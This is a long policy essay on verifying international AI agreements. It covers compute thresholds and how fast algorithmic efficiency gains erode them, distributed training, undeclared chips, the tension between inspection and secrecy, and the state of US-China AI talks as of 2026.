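In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they expected the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited".

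They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the compute needed, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. Their main scheme would put special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and create a "mutually verified data center", where programs could check one side's confidential records without showing them to the other.

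Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic about the near term. They think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, although they also say the vast majority of their methods require years of research first. Until then, they would rely on inspectors to make up for the missing technology. A government that can't yet trust a sensor could send people into the building to count chips, examine cables and watch what happens. Harack and colleagues want a system that protects each side's secrets, and much of the five years would go into building it.

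Koopmanschap and Barten go furthest in substituting inspectors' access for verification technology. Where inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, they would have the owner switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that they stay off. This needs no new technology, but the owner loses all the permitted work those chips could have done. Better verification technology would mainly reduce that loss.

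The research published in 2026 is a modest start on the five-year programme. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used a single chip, the building-wide meter has worked only in simulation, and the largest model in the transcript tests had 2 billion weights. Baker and colleagues say the methods based on chips and attached devices need funding, pilot projects and teams that try to defeat them. Until that work is done, they say, states will probably be able to get around these methods. To have a system by about 2030 that protects their secrets, governments would need to begin the work soon.

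## What can checks on compute miss?

Even if researchers finish that work and inspectors can count every operation on every registered chip, a state could still acquire AI that the treaty was meant to prevent. The number of operations is a rough measure of a model's ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number. They can also improve a model after its main training run, or use chips that inspectors don't know about. Some military models need so little training that a cap on large runs wouldn't affect them.

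### Better algorithms shrink the training run

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth worried that more efficient methods would weaken controls on compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) have since estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They based this on 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests, which they used to place the models' abilities and the tests' difficulty on a single scale.

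The forbidden run of 10^26 operations needed about 29,000 H100s and 40 megawatts for 100 days. At the sixfold rate, a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about 4,800 chips and 7 megawatts, and after two years with about 800 chips and 1 megawatt. Satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, so they would no longer reliably detect such a run after roughly nine months. The chips would cost about $25 million after two years, down from $900 million. If each dollar also bought 1.3 times as much computing every year, a rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the cost would be closer to $15 million.

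Earlier estimates of the efficiency gain were lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put it at about threefold a year, as did Scher and Thiergart. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites an older rate, a doubling every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold a year. The choice of rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
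|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 17,000 chips, 24 MW | 10,000 chips, 14 MW |
| 3-fold | 9,700 chips, 13 MW | 3,200 chips, 4 MW |
| 6-fold | 4,800 chips, 7 MW | 800 chips, 1 MW |

None of these rates has to hold for a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An average over 38 tests can hide the fact that the compute required is falling very quickly for one ability and hardly at all for another. Even within game-playing, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, the number of training examples a system needs halves every 5 to 20 months, which is a 1.5-fold to about 5-fold reduction each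 year.

The average may also overstate what a secret project could do. Part of the apparent reduction in compute comes from distillation, which depends on someone having already done a large training run. A state pursuing an ability that no model has yet would benefit less from distillation. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that improving algorithms is intellectual work that AI may take over relatively early, and that this could push the rate above its present level.

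### What happens to a fixed threshold

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

Those estimates can be a long way off. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The two statements could both be true, since Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's models and Sacks was describing the leading ones. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir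 Nesov argued that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations.

The US government set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023, when no released model was known to have used that many. A treaty with the same threshold would have allowed most of the models that one leading company released three years later. Even if verification had worked perfectly, inspectors would have found that these models broke no rule.

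Baker and colleagues anticipate this problem, noting that even if inspectors can prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, someone still has to establish whether that number addresses the danger. Strictly speaking, an outdated threshold is a failure of drafting rather than verification, but a government worried about its security would be no better off than if verification had failed. Nitze's standard requires warning of any militarily significant violation, and under an outdated threshold a militarily significant model may not count as a violation.

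Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports that. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips. At a round figure of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest goes on serving customers, experiments and smaller runs, which a rule about the size of single runs would not cover.

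### Lowering the threshold

Negotiators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, keeping the cap at the ability that 10^26 operations produce today would mean cutting the threshold to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Under Shavit's method, the number of inspectors needed would also rise about sixfold each year, from about 23 to 140 and then to 840. That would still be affordable, although 840 is three times as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2021.

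The politics would be harder. Nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for decades because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. An AI treaty would have to lower its compute threshold, either on an automatic schedule based on a rate that experts dispute or through a new negotiation every year. Each cut would also extend the treaty to companies and universities that had never been near the frontier of AI.

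The US debate over domestic rules illustrates this. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the older figure. The framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In November Sacks objected that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. Anthropic's financial test would spare most small companies, but it would be of little use in a treaty because a secret government laboratory has no revenue and doesn't publish its budget.

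Anthropic also expects that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make more sense. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a similar scheme in November 2026. Laboratories would set common limits based partly on a model's "pretraining loss", and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A developer that found a better algorithm would reach the limit sooner, so nobody would have to revise the limit every year.

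But nobody can measure the loss of a model they don't know about, and a state that trained one in secret would be unlikely to submit it for testing. A large training run, however, uses chips and electricity whether or not anyone declares it. A limit on abilities therefore works best alongside checks on compute, with a large run triggering a test.

### Abilities added after pretraining

Kaplan stresses another weakness of loss, which is that it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5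 had a better loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the test conditions varied, so the comparisons are rough.

The shift towards reinforcement learning seems to have sped up overall AI progress. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its own index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

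A cap on training can include this stage if it counts every operation that went into the finished model. According to a clarification that backslashN cites, Anthropic's figures already count them all. A treaty that counted only pretraining would leave a large gap, and Radar Digital reports Kaplan's warning that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

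During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at problems, which is inference. The electricity sensors tested in 2026 recognised training by its repeated cycle of calculation and updating, so a stage that mixes training with inference is probably harder to classify. Inspectors at a declared site could still use compute accounting, because it covers all of a chip's working hours, whatever the chip was doing.

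### Heavier use of a finished model

A model can also do more after training if its owner lets it work longer on each problem. Suppose a model uses 50 billion of its weights for each token, which takes about 10^11 operations. Writing ten million tokens to work on one very hard problem would then take about 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the 10^26 cap. A single H100 could in theory do this in under an hour, without inspectors noticing and without breaking any rule on training.

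Heavy inference on a large scale is much more visible. Solving a million such problems a day would keep about 29,000 chips busy, as many as the forbidden training run. Checks on compute can limit how widely a state uses heavy inference but can't stop it from applying a strong model to a few important problems. How serious this is depends on the danger. Replacing a large part of a country's researchers would take a great many chips, but finding one flaw in a widely used program might not.

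### Counting all of a company's computing

Some newer proposals deal with these gaps by counting everything a developer's chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing in chip-hours, label each job by purpose and publish the totals. In its example, a company that uses 66 per cent of its compute to make models more capable would cut that share to 20 per cent and use 51 per cent to serve customers. The limit would cover reinforcement learning and research experiments as well as the final training run, so it would apply even if no single run crossed a threshold.

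When efficiency is improving rapidly, this works better than a cap on single runs, because it limits the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But someone has to decide which jobs count. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather include some harmless work than leave out real capabilities research. They note that the simplest robust definition would include everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is a reasonable simplification, but a good idea for a more efficient algorithm might come from a fairly small experiment.

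Dean and Larsen think their basic logging system would not withstand serious pressure to cheat, and argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, the audits could show whether the company has cut its research by two thirds, but could not rule out one forbidden run. At a company with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, 6 per cent is about 45,600 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in nine weeks.

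Companies have begun to publish figures of this sort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people can oversee its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. A rival government would want far stronger proof, but these efforts should show which records are useful and how hard they are to check. A voluntary scheme inside one country also provides no information about laboratories that don't take part.

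Governments could go further and limit the total number of AI chips a country may own or switch on. Inspectors would then not need to tell whether a computing job was for research or customer service. But the limit would burden hospitals and shops as well as AI laboratories, so it would be very hard to win support for it in peacetime. It would also do nothing about chips missing from the register.

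### Training across several sites

Developers have usually trained their largest models in one place, because slow links between sites hold up the constant exchange of updates that training requires. Researchers are working on methods that let distant groups of chips work independently for longer and exchange less data. As these methods improve, it becomes easier to spread a forbidden training run across smaller sites instead of housing it in one enormous building.

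Spreading a training run across many sites is a serious problem for satellites and for meters on a building's power supply. It is a much smaller problem for a chip register, because the run still needs at least as many chips. A random sample of registered chips is just as likely to include one used in the run whether those chips are in one hall or twenty. More sites also mean more purchases, more staff and more network traffic for someone to notice.

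It is hard to judge from industry practice how far methods for spreading training across sites have come. The largest single sites are still growing quickly, which suggests that companies find it easier to keep chips together. But companies have no reason to hide their training, and a state that did might accept a large loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training out with little loss, and it seems wise for a treaty's designers to assume the same.

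### Undeclared chips and secret sites

Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking declared ones. Better algorithms make this task harder every year, because fewer chips can do the same work. The million or so chips that investigators might be unable to trace would fill 34 clusters of 29,000 today. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, they could fill more than 200 equally capable clusters a year later. Until they wear out, unregistered chips may be able to do more each year, even if their share of the world's computing power shrinks.

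The secret project would have to know the better algorithms, so it matters whether companies publish them. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A held that companies could safely do so because monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit the algorithms. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures undermine that reasoning, and another commenter concludes that a pause in AI development could not last as long as Plan A's designers expected. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations and algorithms improve threefold, a developer still has to find enough compute for 10^26. These are guesses by forum users, but Nesov is right to ask how much compute is needed, a question nobody outside the companies can answer well.

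Intelligence collection is the main reply to the problem of hidden sites, and it doesn't depend only on a site's size, because agencies can watch people as well as buildings. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in American journals. A project that gathered a country's best AI researchers might leave a similar gap. But a site with 800 chips needs fewer engineers than one with 29,000, so fewer people might talk. Human sources become less useful as runs shrink, though they probably lose less of their value than satellites do.

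### Military models that were always small

A cap on training compute would not cover most of the systems that early skeptics had in mind. Training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, in the standard way takes roughly 3 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 could in theory perform in about two hours. A military model that recognises vehicles might need ten or a hundred times as many, still far below the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

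Lowering the threshold enough to cover such a model would also cover student projects and hospital software, and inspectors would learn almost nothing from so many declarations. A government worried about autonomous drones would have to inspect the weapons, restrict their physical features or watch how they behave, and would face all the difficulties of those approaches. Intelligence agencies can help with large programmes, but they would struggle to distinguish an army's software team from any other.

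Efficiency gains widen this gap somewhat. A small model can now do things that once needed a large one, so more military tasks will fit on a computer that a drone can carry.

### Which gaps are closing

Checks inside known data centres will probably miss less over time, because sensors, logs and compute accounting are all improving and drafters can write rules that cover reinforcement learning and large-scale inference. Verifiers should also be able to handle training runs spread across sites, as long as the chips are registered. The outlook is worse for checks on small clusters and unregistered chips, because every improvement in algorithms makes this hardware more useful, and a fixed compute threshold has already become badly outdated in three years.

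How long checks on compute stay useful depends mostly on how fast those improvements continue. At the sixfold rate, the ability that now takes 29,000 chips would need only 16, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft would leave unmonitored, in a little over four years. At threefold it would take nearly seven years, and at the older rate of 1.7-fold about fourteen. If a verification system took five years to be ready, as Harack and colleagues expected, the fastest rate would make it too late to keep today's most advanced abilities out of reach, but it could still cover the larger runs needed for new ones.

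These rates are unlikely to hold exactly for so long. The sixfold figure comes from a period when companies spent tens of billions of dollars on compute and faced almost no limits on their research. If Kaplan is right about how much AI research depends on compute, a treaty that restricted research as well as large training runs would slow the gains that could make it obsolete. A treaty that capped only the final training run would let companies use the compute they saved to find better algorithms.

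## Would verification reveal too many secrets?

A government can believe that inspectors would catch any serious cheating and still refuse to let them in. While checking whether anyone had exceeded a training cap, inspectors might also find out how quickly a country can gather its chips for one project, which sites work for its intelligence agencies, and how its best AI company trains a model. A rival could use some of this in a war, and the company's competitors could use the rest. Better sensors don't remove this objection and could strengthen it by revealing more.

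### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states hold back from arms control because inspectors checking compliance would also learn things that could help the inspectors' side in a war or an arms race. This would explain why two rivals rarely negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce, even though they would save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could give the other side enough access.

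A deal with inspections therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth trying. They must also learn so little else that their government would rather keep the deal than exploit what they learned.

In an example with invented numbers, a state gains 3 points of security if it cheats successfully and loses 1 if inspectors catch it. Cheating leaves it worse off on average once the chance of detection exceeds 75 per cent. If each visit has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, three visits a year would expose it about 66 per cent of the time and four about 76 per cent, so the other side needs at least four. Suppose also that after more than six visits, the inspectors' government would know enough about the state's defences to gain by attacking. The two sides can agree on four, five or six visits. If each visit revealed twice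 as much about the defences, the safe maximum would fall to three, which is too few to deter cheating, so the two sides could not agree on a number.

A similar problem arose in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year. Inspections would also have created opportunities to spy, and Nikita Khrushchev offered only three. As Daley recounts, the two sides also disagreed about other things, but the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

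An agreement needs more inspection when a country could cheat quickly and gain a lot by it. A government that expects the most advanced AI to bring lasting dominance would therefore demand very thorough checks. How much inspection a country can safely allow depends mostly on what other secrets it keeps near what the inspectors examine.

In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the two sides could keep adding inspections until any cheating would be caught. But the model assumes that inspections cost nothing, never produce false alarms and, with enough access, are certain to detect cheating. These assumptions fit AI badly, since Kimpson's electricity sensor raised false alarms and inspectors could search a whole country without finding a copied model on a disk.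 Even if every secret could be protected, other obstacles to an AI treaty would remain.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections' failure to reassure the outside world contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so protecting the regime may not have been its only motive for obstructing inspections.

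Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which each could count through its own spying. Cold War negotiators mostly limited weapons that each side could monitor by itself, and added inspections only when both sides judged the risk mild.

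Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. A few enormous arms races make up most of that share, so the figure is good evidence that the trade-off mattered in some of the most important cases, but weaker evidence of how often it is decisive.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what a treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Turning the material into weapons is quick and needs little space, and a state could disguise it as ordinary explosives testing at any of its military bases. Inspectors would therefore have to visit many bases, where they would also see a great deal unrelated to the ban. By the same reasoning, states should find it easier to accept a cap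 on very large training runs than a rule on what the software in their drones may do.

What inspectors learn also depends on who owns the site and how open the country is. In a civilian company's plant, in a country with a free press, they learn little that the government was hiding. In a closed country where the army runs the plant, they might learn about corruption or discontent among officers. China would therefore probably reveal more political secrets than the United States by accepting the same inspection of a data centre. American companies, which lead in AI, would probably reveal more trade secrets.

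### How the early writers applied it to AI

In 2021 Mittelsteadt named secrecy as one of three reasons people dismissed inspections of AI systems, alongside the complexity of the software and the lack of visible traces. He observed that competition gives states and companies a reason to hide which of their systems contain AI and how the algorithms work. He conceded that verification would "indeed seem impossible" if inspectors needed access to everything, and he designed his inspection zones to get around this problem.

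In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre quoted Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and warned that inspections could expose weaknesses in a country's weapons. They thought software might one day be able to check other software without revealing private information. States might instead decide that inspection is worth the exposure, as they have under nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards, however, mostly apply to states with no nuclear weapons to hide.

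Lamberth and Scharre also pointed out that continuous monitoring, though reassuring in peacetime, could be dangerous in a crisis. If a device on each weapon alerted inspectors whenever its software changed, a military that improved its software just before a conflict would reveal its preparations for war. Even if it had broken no rule, other states might assume that it was cheating or about to attack.

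Commercial secrets make the problem worse for AI than for most weapons. A training method worth billions to a competitor would also help a rival state build a better model, so governments have security reasons to protect their companies' secrets as well as their own.

### Confirming one fact and hiding the rest

Researchers have since designed checks that would answer a single question and disclose very little else. To verify a training cap, for example, a data centre could keep detailed records of what its chips have done and give inspectors only hashes of them, which commit it to the records without showing them. A program that both governments have examined would then read the records on an isolated computer, confirm that they match the hashes, add up the operations in each run, and report only whether any run exceeded 10^26. The "mutually verified data center" that Harack and colleagues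 proposed would work in a similar way. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the underlying data.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but if inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would let them narrow the size of a company's largest run to about a thousandth of the original range. The treaty should therefore fix the question and limit how often inspectors can ask it.

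Daley thinks even this may not be enough. A series of simple reports could show how often a laboratory runs big experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power data and job advertisements, and could store them to analyse again in ten years with better AI. Daley would therefore require what he calls "filterability". Monitoring systems would have to separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state would be able to check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on.

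Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He calls it conjecture whether this would work across a whole treaty, against a government trying to extract secrets.

Cryptography also does not solve some of the hardest parts of the problem. A proof can show that the records add up to less than the cap, but not that they are true. To check that, inspectors need trustworthy devices inside the data centre. The owner may suspect that such a device contains a hidden transmitter, or a switch that could shut the site down in a war. Cankaya and colleagues' passive splitters are a promising answer for network cables, but they are still a design.

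Secret sites are an even harder problem. To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for chips that belong to armies and intelligence agencies. A government can hide what a chip has computed much more easily than it can hide the chip's location from inspectors who have to check that it exists. The government could leave its secret sites out of the agreement, but then its rival would have to find them without help.

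### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Politicians and officials in the rival state who dislike the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the first state's fear of espionage.

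AI speeds up this cycle because the tools that help inspectors spot a forbidden run also help them work out other secrets from the same data. In the invented example, suppose better analysis raised the chance of detection from 30 to 60 per cent per visit, so that two visits were enough instead of four. If the new tools also doubled what each visit revealed about the state's defences, the safe maximum would fall from six visits to three, and the two sides could still agree. If they quadrupled it, the maximum would fall to one, and a deal would no longer be possible. Daley is therefore right that a better monitor can narrow the room for agreement, but only if it reveals secrets faster than it improves detection. Designers can influence that, for example by having the data analysed on a sealed computer instead of handed over.

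The other half of the argument is political. The figures of three and seven inspections a year reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a seismologist's calculation. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes a dispute over "cavity decoupling", in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground hole. The method was real, but its usefulness to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

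Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same with every conceivable way of hiding chips. They would sometimes be right, but a claim that AI "cannot be verified" may depend as much on the speaker's tolerance for risk as on what inspectors can detect.

Daley proposes testing whether these doubts are justified before anyone negotiates a treaty. Teams would try to defeat proposed systems under conditions agreed in advance, other teams would repeat the tests, and a panel trusted by both sides would publish the results without explaining how to cheat. New demands for access would then have to rest on evidence. The scientific expert group for the test ban talks did something similar, but it took two decades, which is far too long for AI. Daley therefore wants short testing cycles, which each country could begin separately.

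States have also escaped this cycle before. Coe and Vaynman point out that the first round of INF Treaty talks failed when the risk from inspections seemed severe, and the second succeeded once it seemed mild. The United States and the Soviet Union then inspected each other's missile bases. Each had to consider the remaining exposure tolerable, which is a lower standard than keeping every secret.

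Another reply is that rivals already know some of what inspectors would learn. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, urges AI companies to publish technical measurements, including how computing, data and model design relate to ability. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably understand these relationships already, so publishing them would be unlikely to shift the balance between the two countries. This is plausible for facts about the industry as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the secrets governments would worry about most, such as a company's unpublished methods or the location of an intelligence agency's chips.

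Fujimoto and Benz argue more generally that arms control is unprepared for military AI, and that it may be too early for treaties because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. For now, they point to confidence-building measures instead. They also note that companies, not governments, are leading the development of AI. A government that offered a rival access to its country's best AI laboratories would therefore be offering secrets that mostly belong to companies.

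The best answer to the skeptics is that their doubts are a much stronger reason to delay signing a treaty than to delay testing the tools for verifying it. If useful verification takes five years to build, governments that don't start until they know what they want will then have to wait five years for it.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

Two leading AI companies have given outsiders unusual access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

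More companies have promised some form of outside review. In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

These arrangements are encouraging for domestic oversight because they suggest that a company can show outsiders sensitive work and still control what reaches the public. But they are weak evidence that rival states would accept similar access, because they barely test the condition that Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. METR gains no military advantage from knowing how Anthropic trains a model. Anthropic compared its visitors to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to the bank's own government, while an inspector from a rival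 state would answer to the government that could benefit most from the company's secrets.

The company also has protections against an evaluator that it would lack against a foreign state. It can choose whom to admit, hold them to a contract, sue them and end the arrangement. Redactions would be a bigger problem under a treaty, because a state that could redact parts of an inspector's report could hide a violation.

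Evaluators mostly assess how risky a company's models are and how well it manages them, but a treaty inspector would need to know whether the company or its government was training models at an undisclosed site. A state that planned to cheat would also try to deceive its inspectors, whereas a company that invites evaluators usually hopes to win their approval.

The programmes could still help with a later treaty by showing which records an outsider needs and which redactions make a report useless. But China would be unlikely to accept a certificate from an American auditor chosen and paid by an American company.

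### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. According to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, by the US nonprofit Asia Society, China announced the talks as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society thought competition between the two countries left the talks vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and relative advantage.

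Former US officials supported US-China AI talks because they said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That prospect gives Beijing as much reason to say little as it gives Washington to attend.

In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. In their statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was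 reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The dialogue will also cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the alert channel needs inspectors, because each government decides what it discloses.

The pledge that followed would be much harder to check. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The broader version would cover a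 drone choosing a single target, while the narrower one might not. The reported terms include no way to check either. The pledge may still be useful if both governments would rather keep people in charge anyway, as NSCAI argued about nuclear launch decisions.

The two countries remain much further apart on chips. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders met in Shenzhen. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. China would have reason to suspect that an American proposal to register its chips was meant to help enforce those restrictions. It might also fear that the register would show Washington where China's chip supply was weakest.

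According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo argues that verification technology would let the US and China slow down together without naively trusting each other.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries might verify shared commitments on AI safety. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how to develop verification tools that both sides would trust. They say the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with the authorities. Joint tests could start on computers that hold no secrets, so that each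 side could measure how much a device reveals before deciding whether to allow it in a real data centre.
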